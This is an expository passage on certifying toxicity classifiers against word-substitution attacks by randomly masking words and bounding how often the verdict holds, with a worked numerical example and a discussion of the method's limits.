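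Chai and colleagues describe a statistical alternative, in which a program scores many randomly altered versions of a text and calculates a lower limit on how often the classifier gives the same verdict. Suppose it hides 16 of the 20 words in a comment at random, 1,000 times, and the classifier flags 900 of these versions. With 95% confidence, the classifier would flag at least 88% of all such versions. Any one word is visible in 20% of them, so changing it can alter at most 20% of the verdicts. At least 68% would still be "toxic", so the majority verdict can't flip. Changing two words affects at most 37% of versions, leaving a majority of at least 51%. Changing three could affect 51%, so the method can't guarantee the verdict if more than two words change.

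Chai and colleagues object that such methods treat every word as equally likely to change, while attackers choose the most important ones. The proof is still valid, because the guarantee in this example holds whichever two words the attacker picks. The objection applies to how many words the method can cover and how accurate it is.

More seriously, a proof covers only the permitted edits, so an attacker can use a new misspelling that the synonym list leaves out. If the list includes words that change the meaning, a classifier that satisfies the proof must ignore a change it should notice, as happened with the handwritten digits that Tramèr and colleagues altered.

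Hiding words also works badly for short insults. When a single word makes a 20-word comment toxic, only a fifth of the versions show that word, so most look harmless and the classifier labels even the unedited comment harmless. No method can correctly guarantee a "toxic" label for every replacement of that word, because some replacements would make the comment harmless.
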